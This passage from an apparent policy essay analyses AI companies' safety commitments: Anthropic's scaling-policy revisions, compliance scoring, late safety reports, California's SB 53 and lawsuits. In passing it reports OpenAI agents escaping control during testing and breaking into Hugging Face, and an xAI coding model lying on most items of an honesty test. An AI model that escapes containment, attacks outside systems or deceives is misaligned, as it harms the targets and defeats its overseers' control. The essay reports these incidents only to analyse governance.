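| Anthropic 3.2 | No rule about to apply | Tighter | None in the changelog | Changelog and redline |
| Anthropic 3.3 | Unclear | Unclear | General | Changelog and redline |
| Anthropic 3.4 | A week before METR's plausible crossing date | Mixed | Specific | Changelog and redline |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A day before a major release | Mostly looser | Partly specific | Public announcement |
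| Google DeepMind 3.0 | Unclear | Mixed | Partly specific | Public announcement |

Anthropic gave more reasons for version 3.0, one of its loosest revisions, than for any other revision, and almost none for the amendment that gave the Trust more power. Companies have to justify weaker rules to their critics but are rarely asked why they accepted stricter ones.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

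The rewrite set off a dispute about what Anthropic had promised. Oliver Habryka, who runs a nonprofit that hosts much of the AI safety community's online discussion, wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, like Ulysses tied to his mast. When he asked them whether Anthropic had broken an earlier, vaguer promise not to push AI capabilities forward, they told him that the scaling policy, by contrast, was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it.

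Others had understood the policy similarly. In the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, co-director Sarah Myers West summarised it as Anthropic's pledge to stop building tools if their capabilities outstripped its ability to control them. Some critics add that people made career decisions based on the promise.

Karnofsky replies that Anthropic always stated its right to revise the policy. He had expected large changes from the start because other new projects he had worked on ended up almost unrecognisable. His 2024 primer on if-then commitments also suggested escape clauses for when a careless competitor was close to building more capable models. He is surprised to have seen so few specific examples of who promised what to whom. He says the rewrite took about a year of effort and that people should judge a revision on its merits.

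The published texts support him on Anthropic's right to revise its policy. The first policy had a procedure for amendments, and Anthropic followed it. Anthropic had also not concluded that it was unable to provide the required safeguards, so in a narrow sense it withdrew the pause commitment before the commitment applied.

But outsiders cannot tell from a right to revise how the company intends to use it. Habryka's complaint is about what employees led him to expect, and they apparently did not tell him that the commitment would lapse if competitors failed to match it. His account is one person's memory of private conversations, though it fits what Anthropic published. Williams and Freund also think Anthropic gave the impression that the commitment was binding and failed to correct it. Dated emails or recruiting material could show how often staff promised a binding commitment and whether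 the leadership knew.

The year of work on the rewrite suggests that Anthropic did not drop the commitment on impulse to rescue one product launch. But if that work began in early 2025, Anthropic was already reconsidering the policy when it published version 2.2 that May, with the public commitment still in the opening sentence. A company that is seriously considering withdrawing a promise could tell the people who rely on it.

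Karnofsky's appeal to the merits is a fair way to decide whether the new policy is better than the old one, but it doesn't show how far outsiders can rely on Anthropic's next commitment. If a company revises a rule whenever it finds a good enough argument, its rules describe what it currently thinks is wise, and outsiders can rely on them only until it changes its mind. Even a correct revision would make the company's commitments somewhat less reliable.

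### The November 2026 statement

The dispute reached a wider audience on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning of its dangers, and of using "safety branding" to court investors even as it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

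The signatories included the Nobel laureate Oliver Hart, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Constantin (2026) noted in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that they ranged from AI safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. In their announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026), the organisers presented the statement as a challenge to the gap between Anthropic's branding and its conduct. According to Constantin, one of their charges was that in February the company had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

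That charge is accurate, but "quietly" is mostly unfair. Anthropic announced version 3.0 and explained it at length, and critics were debating it within days. The word fits version 2.1 better, because the company left a withdrawn promise out of its summary. The statement also doesn't include a demand that Anthropic restore the pause commitment, which would have been difficult for a group that included accelerationists.

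Amodei defended the company's strategy the same month in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that careful developers can reduce the risk from the whole industry by setting an example that others copy. He admits to many mistakes but thinks the record validates the approach. He considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, though he now wants the industry to slow down. He proposes laws that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to an employee's, which it committed to do without waiting for its competitors.

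Amodei also writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is much weaker than the commitment in Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, when the company promised to pause if it lacked particular safeguards for a particular level of capability. Amodei's statement depends on what the company's leaders believe about AI in general, and no test result would oblige them to change their minds.

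*AISN #86* reports that the statement had more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Yet Anthropic's share sale raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the largest offering on record. Nobody knows what the shares would have fetched if Anthropic had kept its old policy, and investors might even have paid less for a company that could be forced to pause. But any penalty from investors for the revision was too small to prevent a record sale, so outsiders should not count on the stock market to make such revisions expensive.

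### Making revisions more costly

A company could make its own commitments harder to loosen by requiring advance notice. Suppose Anthropic had to publish any loosening of its policy 60 days before it took effect, but could tighten the policy immediately. Neither version 2.1 nor version 2.2 would have been in force when the company activated ASL-3. Anthropic would have had to meet the old security standard, delay Opus 4, or admit that it was breaking its own rule. The notice period would have made little difference to version 3.0, because no model was about to trigger a pause.

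A stronger rule would apply the old text to every model already in training when the company proposed the change. Companies would object that this could lock in a mistake for months. To address this, they could let a body without a financial stake, such as Anthropic's Trust, approve urgent exceptions, provided it published its reasons.

Anthropic's next revision will be a good test. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), Anthropic planned in October to write a new framework on how fast AI development should proceed. It has since declared that it has met its AI research threshold, and is still working out the consequences. If the January framework changes any of those consequences, it will be the first version in which Anthropic has rewritten a rule after declaring that the rule's trigger had been met.

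## Keeping a commitment: compliance records and legal force

While a commitment is in force and no exception applies, a company either keeps it or breaks it. To judge which, an outsider needs to know what the text requires and what the company did, which the company often keeps secret. Besides "kept" and "broken", a fair scorer needs verdicts for commitments that have not yet applied because no model has reached their threshold, and for cases where there is too little public evidence to tell.

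### Scoring the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on the eight promises that the White House secured in 2023. Fifteen of the companies signed that year, and Apple joined in July 2024. The paper split the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For example, the promise to protect unreleased model weights became three indicators: whether the company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, whether it runs a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to the staff who need it.

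A company got the point for an indicator if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator describes. There were 480 judgements (16 × 30). Two researchers made each judgement separately, and the whole team discussed their disagreements.

The two agreed on 363 of the 480, or 75.6%. They would have agreed on about half by chance, so Cohen's kappa is only about 0.51. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording, such as "protect children", which doesn't specify what a company must do. They gave Meta that point for its work with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

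Scores ranged from 83.3% for OpenAI, which earned 25 of the 30 points, to 13.3% for Apple, which earned four. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 76.7% and Microsoft 73.3%, and the average was about 53%.

The companies did best on provenance, which means marking AI-generated audio and images so that people can recognise them. They averaged 92.2%, but half of them did not make models that generate audio or images and mostly got the points by default. The eight that made such models averaged 83.9%, still the best result for any commitment.

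Model weight security was the weakest area. Eleven companies scored zero, and the highest score was two points out of three, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft received. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results. The lower figure must be right, because with eleven zeros and no score above two, the average could not exceed 21%.

These zeros mean only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that the eleven companies protected their weights. A company might have excellent security and publish nothing about it, because describing it could help a thief. Wang and colleagues also point out that, apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish evidence of what they did.

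If compliance scores depend on published evidence, a company that keeps a promise but publishes nothing scores the same as one that breaks it. Suppose that 60% of companies keep a promise and half of those publish evidence of it, while the other 40% break it and have no evidence to publish. Then 70% of companies score zero, even though three in seven of them (0.30 / 0.70) kept the promise.

Asking the companies helps a little, but this method relies on each company's description of its own conduct. Wang and colleagues cite a journalist who questioned the first seven signatories in 2024 and got answers from six. The answers contained evidence of red-teaming and watermarking, but less evidence of information sharing.

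### Late, missing and disputed safety reports

A promise to publish something is much easier to check, because failing to publish is itself the breach. Outsiders can therefore say with some confidence that six of the original sixteen Seoul signatories failed to publish a safety framework on time. A company can still dispute whether its promise covered a particular model.

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's test results and limits. It called the release experimental and published a card about three weeks later. Google had promised the White House that it would report on all significant new public releases. The card was late if an experimental model that anyone can use counts as a public release. Otherwise, a company can postpone any safety report by calling its release experimental. Sixty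 British parliamentarians took the stricter view that August, in a letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments.

Gallagher describes a similar dispute from February 2026 in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that records changes to companies' safety policies and alleged violations of them. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February, Google released an updated Deep Think mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

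When the Midas Project asked for the new evaluations, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the evaluations of that model applied. The spokesperson later said that Google had run further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the launch was safe. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model since the update. If so, the public used a new frontier model for seven days while Google cited evaluations of the previous one. Google may well have run the tests it promised, but nobody outside the company could see them.

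xAI's record is worse. Besides finishing its framework late, the company released Grok 4 in July 2025 but did not publish the model card until August. The framework had an unusually clear rule that barred xAI from deploying a model that lies more than half of the time on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure. According to Gallagher, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 a week after finishing the framework, even though the model lied 71.9% of the time on MASK.

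xAI's defence was that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that a coding model, which often acts on its own, arguably poses a greater risk of escaping control. Whichever of them is right about the risk, xAI would have a better case if it had written the exemption into the framework before it needed it. The company later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. It may have worked to get the model under the limit, or trained it to do well on that one test, or simply been lucky.

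### Failures that companies disclose themselves

Some of the best evidence of non-compliance comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic disclosed its four shortfalls under its first policy and the classifier gap it had missed for eleven months. OpenAI acknowledged, deep in the safety report for its model GPT-5.3-Codex, that its safeguards might not appear to meet the standard in its framework.

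A scorer who only counts known breaches would rank a company that finds and publishes its breaches below one that never looks for any. If both companies broke four rules, the first would have four breaches on its record and the second would have none. Reporting even a trivial failure shows that someone was checking. A scorecard should therefore record who discovered each breach and how long that took.

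Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), cited by Gallagher, find that external assessments of compliance with the frameworks remain limited. The Midas Project's Watchtower dashboard lists incidents. It can show that a company broke a particular rule, but it cannot support a ranking because it does not count the rules that each company kept.

### What changes when the law requires compliance

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, applies a standard definition of accountability from political theory: others must be able to observe an organisation's conduct, and a competent body must be able to demand a justification and impose consequences. Rost compares six ways of governing AI, including American medical device regulation and the EU's AI Act, and rates AI companies' voluntary commitments the weakest. Rost acknowledges that the ratings are one person's judgement, but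 it is hard to disagree with this one. A company that breaks a purely voluntary framework may face criticism, but nobody can compel it to justify its conduct.

Three sets of rules now go further:

| Rules | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents | $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
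| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a framework and follow it, and report safety incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | Signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | Write a framework, apply it, and give the EU's AI Office access to it | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act | Published in July 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |

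California's SB 53 was the first American law to regulate the developers of frontier models, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company that fails to follow its own framework violates the law, even if no other rule forbids what it did. So does a company that makes a materially misleading statement about its compliance. Only the state's attorney general can sue to enforce the law.

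The EU Code works differently because companies choose whether to sign it. The AI Act itself is binding, and a company can use the Code to show that it meets the Act's requirements. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The EU's penalties are much larger than the American ones. A penalty of 3% of revenue would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue.

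California's maximum fine is small by comparison. Gallagher reports that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year in early 2026, so the maximum fine for one violation would have equaled about 26 minutes of revenue. A company that weighed only the fine against the value of an early release would ignore the fine. It might worry more about a public finding that it broke the law and about internal documents that a lawsuit could reveal.

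All three sets of rules let companies decide most of the content. SB 53 requires a framework to cover certain subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, cybersecurity and the internal use of models, but the company only has to describe its approach to each. A company can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

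Some people see this looseness as a virtue. Gallagher cites the policy analyst Dean Ball, who argues that the technology changes too fast for legislators to define good standards. Gallagher accepts this but argues that companies should not write the standards either, and points to financial accounting, where an independent board writes the rules under a regulator's supervision.

The Hugging Face break-in exposed another gap in SB 53. The law requires companies to report incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, but the broadcaster KQED found that it expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running when its models escaped. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called its narrow scope a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In August, OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California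 to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The separate duty to follow a published framework could still apply to such a test, but only if the test violated a commitment in the framework.

The state laws may not last. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, and Gallagher notes that it proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks in their place. A draft federal bill from Anthropic, which leaked in the autumn, would also have overridden significant parts of state law, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026).

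### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 had been in force for less than six weeks when the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating it. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project read OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as requiring a model with that rating to have safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. OpenAI had released the model without showing that it met that standard.

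OpenAI told Nolan (2026), who covered the allegation for Fortune, that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". It argued that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that OpenAI had meant to require these safeguards only for a model that could also work independently for long periods (long-range autonomy). Gallagher reports that Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the text and found no ambiguity.

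OpenAI's reading has a serious weakness even if it is what the company intended. OpenAI also said it had no robust way to evaluate long-range autonomy, so a model could have both capabilities and still not trigger the safeguards, because no test could establish that it had long-range autonomy.

The case also shows how vague wording can protect a company from a legal duty to follow its own rules. A judge would first have to decide what OpenAI had promised, and would resolve any real ambiguity in OpenAI's favor even though OpenAI wrote the text. The Midas Project could publish its allegation but could not sue under SB 53. Gallagher notes that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a release.

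### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The first page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Both are much older than any AI statute, and the state can use them against a company in any industry.

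Bonta alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain its models. The passage does not name the Preparedness Framework or any other policy. He uses the alleged breach to support a broader charge of deception. OpenAI had assured the public that it tested models under strict control and constant oversight, but he alleges that it missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped.

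If this argument succeeds, a voluntary promise can acquire legal force simply because the public was entitled to believe it. The remedies could also be far heavier than the fines in SB 53. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit seems to single the company out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the incident.

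The complaint also shows that compliance is hard to investigate, even for a state. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. A researcher working from published documents would have seen much less than either OpenAI or the attorney general's office.

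When OpenAI restructured in 2025, the California Attorney General's Office negotiated concessions from the company, including a commitment to prioritise safety (*Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). Such a commitment is harder to withdraw than a framework because OpenAI made it to an office with the power to oppose its plans.

In a second lawsuit that month, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits argue that Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX have "no realistic plan" to prevent harm from systems they neither fully understand nor control. This argument does not depend on broken promises, so if the nonprofits are right, a company could follow its framework perfectly and still be breaking the law. The plaintiffs rely heavily on the companies' own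 warnings, including a statement in Anthropic's share prospectus that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Company lawyers may conclude that frank statements about risk are dangerous to publish, which would hurt anyone who depends on those statements.

### Vaguer text and second documents

A law that requires a company to follow its own framework penalizes any departure from it. The company can comply by behaving better or by promising less, and promising less is usually easier.

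Anthropic limited its legal commitments without changing its voluntary policy. It had endorsed SB 53, and many people expected its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) to serve as the framework that the law requires. Instead, shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Gallagher describes this document as much less detailed than the RSP, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them. Because the two documents are separate, breaking the RSP would not by itself violate SB 53's requirement that a company follow its framework.

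Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, called the compliance framework a weaker alternative to the RSP in an October 2026 list of complaints about Anthropic, which Mowshowitz reproduces. He objected that the framework has "no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments". This omission is serious because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, before any customer had access to them, and a company that automates its AI research would use models running on its own computers. The RSP requires Risk Reports that cover some internal models, but Anthropic can change that requirement with its board's approval.

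Dario Amodei replied to Calvin and, according to Mowshowitz's summary, defended both the compliance framework and the rewritten RSP as necessary for flexibility. He also counted Anthropic's support for SB 53 among the sacrifices it had made for safety, and wrote that the company had argued for a stronger law than the one that passed.

A reasonable argument for keeping a voluntary policy separate from the legal document is that it lets a company keep setting ambitious goals. Suppose Anthropic wants to set a security goal that it has a 70% chance of meeting on time. In a voluntary policy, the goal can push the company to act, and missing it would only be embarrassing. A prudent lawyer would delete the same goal from a legal document, because Anthropic would have a 30% chance of breaking the law.

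In February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, the strongest promise in its voluntary policy. This makes the argument less persuasive. Fear of fines under SB 53 cannot explain the decision, because the compliance framework had already removed that risk. Anthropic had flexibility under both documents, since the compliance framework demanded little and the company could rewrite the more demanding voluntary policy at will.

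Anthropic could still be sued over the RSP. If the theory behind California's suit against OpenAI holds, Anthropic could be liable for misleading the public about safeguards described in any document. It also has shareholders now, and securities law penalises misleading statements to investors. But a plaintiff would have to prove deception, which is harder than proving that a company failed to follow a rule.

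Legislators could close the loophole by setting minimum content for a company's legal framework, for example at least one binding rule on internal use with a stated threshold and consequence. A company could still promise more in a voluntary document, but it could no longer satisfy the law by promising almost nothing. This would be better than requiring a company to treat every published safety commitment as part of its legal framework, because companies would probably respond to that requirement by publishing fewer commitments.

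### Why a high score does not show influence

Gallagher expects an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance with its Frontier Compliance Framework, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to pass. Scholars of treaties face the same difficulty with shallow agreements, which governments keep easily because these agreements require little change. Companies can also score well on compliance by doing what they would have done anyway.

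In the White House study, companies probably earned several points for things they would have done without the commitments. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities. Wang and colleagues attributed this to market forces, since a company that sells a model wants customers to know what it can do. All 16 also got credit for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a government-run consortium, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement that the researchers accepted as sharing information with the government.

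The pattern among companies is equally ambiguous. The seven that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, while the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6%. Signing early could have made companies more careful, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. That would be a selection effect, in which companies that already meant to behave well are the ones that promise to.

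Suppose 95% of companies keep one commitment, but 95% would have done what it requires anyway. Suppose 40% keep a second commitment, and only 10% would have done what it requires without it. The second commitment changed the conduct of 30% of the companies, while the first changed nothing despite its better compliance record.

Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report on each commitment six months after making it, including whether they acted differently because of it. The White House did not ask for such reports in 2023, so the study can show which companies published evidence of good conduct, but not which ones changed their conduct because of the commitments.

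## What it means for a commitment to have made a difference

A commitment made a difference to a decision, or had counterfactual influence on it, if the same company in the same situation would have decided differently had it never made the commitment. Let D(1) be the decision the company made after committing, and D(0) the decision it would have made had it never committed. If the decision is a quantity, the size of the influence is D(1) − D(0). For example, if a company released a model on 1 June and would have released it on 1 May without the commitment, the commitment delayed the release by 31 days.

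We can observe D(1) in this example, but not D(0). Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, illustrate the problem with a lawsuit in which more than three thousand women claimed that the drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The women had to show that Lipitor can cause diabetes and, separately, that it had caused theirs. An experiment comparing people who take the drug with people who don't can establish the first claim, but it can't settle a particular woman's case, because nobody can observe what would have happened to her without the drug. Similarly, evidence that safety commitments can delay launches would not show that a commitment delayed a particular launch.

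Company decisions also involve luck. If a commitment raises the chance of a delay from 10% to 60%, and the delay happens, the commitment seems to deserve some credit, even though the delay might have happened anyway. The philosopher David Lewis, whose theory is the starting point of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), held that in such cases one event depends on another if the first would have been much less likely without the second.

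### What to hold fixed

Imagining a company without its commitment means deciding what else would have been different. Lewis's standard approach is to keep the past as it was until just before the change. For Anthropic, this means imagining the company in September 2023 with the same founders, money, models and rivals, but no Responsible Scaling Policy. The imagined founders must care as much about safety as the real ones did, because if we inferred from the missing policy that they cared less, we would credit the policy with all the effects of the founders' values.

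It is harder to decide what to hold fixed after the company makes the commitment. Some employees may have joined because of it, and some legislators may have copied it. Dawid and Musio think that no general rule settles such choices, which they call "a matter of imagination rather than science". Their example is the American states that sued tobacco companies for the extra healthcare costs caused by hiding the dangers of smoking. If the companies had been honest, many smokers would have quit and lived longer, which might have cost the health services more. The states' claim makes sense only if one imagines people living as long as they actually did, but in better health.

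A researcher can make a narrow comparison, holding the staff and the laws fixed, to test whether the text of a safety commitment changed one decision. In a broad comparison, the researcher lets the staff and laws vary and estimates how the company would have developed without the commitment. The broad comparison is closer to what most people want to know, but it is much harder to make. Either is legitimate if the researcher says which one they are using, because the same policy could have no influence under the narrow comparison and a lot under the broad one.

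The researcher also has to specify what the company would have promised instead, and which outcome to measure by what date. A company that had not promised to pause might have promised nothing, or it might have promised to "consider" pausing, and these could lead to different decisions. A company will probably release any valuable model eventually, so asking whether a commitment stopped a release is less useful than asking whether it stopped a release in a particular month.

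### Compliance, sincerity and citation

Outsiders often treat three other things as signs of influence, most commonly compliance. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, a 2025 paper, argues for hiring outsiders to check whether a company adheres to its own framework. Anthropic and G42 have committed to such reviews. A review would establish D(1) more reliably, but a company could pass it even if D(0) was the same as D(1).

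A promise is sincere if the leaders intended to keep it when they made it. Such leaders might have acted the same way without a written promise. An insincere promise can still influence what a company does. For example, a chief executive might sign a pledge for publicity and discover two years later that the engineers took it seriously and will not help break it.

Citation means that the company names the commitment as its reason. American courts have had to decide how much a stated reason proves. In *Mt. Healthy City School District Board of Education v. Doyle* (1977), a school board declined to rehire a teacher named Doyle. Its letter cited his call to a radio station about a memo on how teachers should dress, and obscene gestures he had made to students. The Constitution protected the call. The lower courts gave Doyle his job back because the call had played a substantial part in the decision.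 The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that test. It held that once Doyle had shown that the call was a motivating factor, the board should have had the chance to prove that it would have reached the same decision without the call.

A company's announcement that it delayed a model because of its safety policy is weaker evidence than the school board's letter. The company's stated reason makes it look responsible, whereas the board gave a reason that could lose it a lawsuit. The burden of proof should also fall differently. It is fair to ask a company that wants credit for its commitment to show that it would otherwise have launched the model, since the company has the relevant records.

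Researchers who study judges have had the same difficulty with precedent. *A Test of Stare Decisis* says in its literature review that early studies counted how often judges cited earlier cases, which did not adequately capture the effect of precedent. A judge can cite a case that supports a conclusion she had already reached. Spaeth and Segal (1999), in *Majority Rule or Minority Will*, therefore counted precedent as an influence only if it led a justice to a result the justice would not otherwise have reached. They checked whether justices who had opposed a precedent when the Supreme Court set it followed it later, and found that they rarely did. SCOTUSblog reports that in an earlier article by the same two researchers, none of the 15 justices analysed voted for precedent over their own past dissent more than a third of the time.

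This method could work for AI companies. Researchers would learn the most from executives who argued against a commitment when the company adopted it, or later called it too strict, but followed it anyway. Unlike justices, executives seldom publish their dissents, so researchers would need internal records. Spaeth and Segal also found that precedent had some influence in the Court's least prominent cases. If companies are similar, researchers who studied only the most famous launches would miss most of the influence.

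### Four difficult cases

Suppose a company promises never to sell a model designed to make nerve agents, and nobody at the company has ever wanted to. The promise has no influence, because D(1) and D(0) are the same. But a promise can influence one decision and not another. If a new owner wanted to sell such a model five years later and the promise stopped the sale, the promise would have influenced that decision.

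Suppose a company runs short of chips, postpones a launch by a month, and announces that it is taking extra time for the tests its framework requires. The shortage caused the delay, not the framework, even though the company complied with the framework and cited it. The framework may still have affected what the safety team did with the extra month. It could also affect the next launch, if employees quote the announcement to argue for another delay.

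A careful company that would have built the same safeguards without a rule is harder to judge, because its carefulness may not last. Its founders might have built strong filters in 2023 with or without a written rule, but three years of competition might have tempted them to weaken those filters. A written rule could preserve their earlier caution. D(0) is therefore what the company would have done without the rule at the time of the decision, which may differ from what it would have done when it made the promise.

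The last case is an overdetermined decision, which has several causes that would each have been enough on its own. For example, a company's policy, a state law and the company's largest customer might all require a filter against questions about biological weapons. The company would still have installed the filter if any one of these requirements had been missing, so none of them made a difference by itself. If all three had been missing, the company might not have installed it.

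*Probabilities of causation of climate changes* (2017) applies two probabilities to the causes of climate change that are also useful here. The probability of necessary causation is the chance that an event would not have happened without the cause. The probability of sufficient causation is the chance that the cause would have produced the event in a situation where both were absent. In the example, the policy's probability of necessary causation is zero, but its probability of sufficient causation could be high, since the policy might have been enough at a company with no such law or customer. The policy therefore has some value as insurance, because the law could be repealed and the customer could leave.

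Sometimes a commitment stops something that another cause would have stopped soon after. A safety officer might block a launch under the policy on Monday, when the company's lawyers would have blocked it on Tuesday. The policy did stop the launch, but it made only a day's difference. Sometimes another cause is so strong that it leaves little for the commitment to explain. For example, Anthropic suspended two models in June 2026, a day after a government directive. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the directive barred foreign nationals from using them.

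### How a commitment can change decisions

A commitment makes a difference most visibly when it blocks a decision. For example, executives want to launch a model, someone points out that the safeguards it requires are not ready, and the launch is delayed. This usually leaves evidence such as emails, meeting minutes and a missed launch date.

A commitment can also set priorities by pushing a company to act, for example when a security team gets to hire people sooner. The hiring is easy to document, but it is hard to tell how much the commitment contributed, because customers want better security too.

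A commitment also gives safety staff more standing in disputes. A researcher who objects to a launch can point to a written rule the leadership has signed, instead of having only her opinion against a more senior colleague's. The colleague then has to explain why the rule doesn't apply. This works less well if the rule is vague, since the colleague can offer another reading.

A well-known rule can also keep people from making some proposals. A product manager who expects a refusal may never ask to release a model without filters. Suppose that without a policy, product teams would propose 12 risky launches in a year and the executives would approve them all. With the policy, the teams never propose 9 of them, and the executives reject 2 and approve 1. The policy has prevented 11 risky launches, but the records show only 2 rejections. If the teams understood the policy better and proposed none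 of the 12, the policy would have prevented all of them and the records would show no rejections.

The fifth channel is who joins the company and who stays. A strict policy might attract cautious people, who then make cautious decisions without mentioning the policy. Each could correctly tell an interviewer that she would have decided the same way without it, but without the policy someone else might have had her job. The narrow comparison holds the staff fixed, so it leaves out this influence.

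Counting blocked launches therefore understates a policy's influence, possibly by a lot. But a policy that everyone ignores also blocks no launches, so a company that claims its policy works mainly in ways that leave no records needs some evidence. For example, it could show that product plans became more cautious after the policy was adopted in the areas it covered but not in others, or that job applicants with other offers gave the policy as a reason for applying.

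Influence can also be harmful. Employees who trust a policy might stop raising concerns, and legislators who trust it might see less need for a law. In those cases, D(1) and D(0) differ, but the company would have been safer without the commitment.

### Tests for a single decision

To explain a single event, political scientists use process tracing, a method of looking for evidence that can distinguish between explanations. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) describes four kinds of test, which differ in whether failing rules out an explanation and whether passing confirms it.

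A hoop test is one that an explanation must pass. For example, if a commitment caused a delay, the company must have made the commitment before deciding on the delay, and someone involved in the decision must have known about it. Failing either condition rules out the explanation, or nearly so, but meeting both is only weak evidence for it.

A smoking-gun test looks for evidence that would strongly support influence if found, but whose absence would mean little. One example is a message, written before the decision, in which an executive who wants to launch tells a colleague that she is giving up because the policy doesn't allow it. Such a message might not exist even if the policy did influence her, because people often settle these things in conversation.

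A straw in the wind, such as a public statement that credits the policy, shifts the odds slightly in either direction. Collier's example comes from a Sherlock Holmes story in which a guard dog does nothing on the night a racehorse disappears. This suggests but doesn't prove that the dog knew the visitor.

A doubly decisive test both confirms one explanation and eliminates the others. For example, complete minutes might show that the executives had approved a launch, that nothing else was preventing it, and that they reversed the decision when someone read out the rule. If the minutes were known to be complete and showed no such exchange, it would be very unlikely that the rule had blocked a launch. Collier notes that single tests this strong are rare, but that several weaker tests together can have the same effect.

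Collier warns against applying these categories rigidly, and later researchers have treated them as matters of degree. The table gives invented probabilities for the examples. The last two columns show how the odds that the rule caused a delay would change if a search found the evidence or failed to find it.

| Evidence | Chance of finding it if the rule caused the delay | Chance if it did not | Odds if found | Odds if not found |
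|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop: decision-makers knew the rule beforehand | 98% | 70% | × 1.4 | × 0.07 |
| Smoking gun: message from a reluctant executive | 20% | 1% | × 20 | × 0.81 |
| Straw in the wind: public statement credits the rule | 60% | 40% | × 1.5 | × 0.67 |
| Doubly decisive: minutes show a reversal | 95% | 2% | × 47.5 | × 0.05 |

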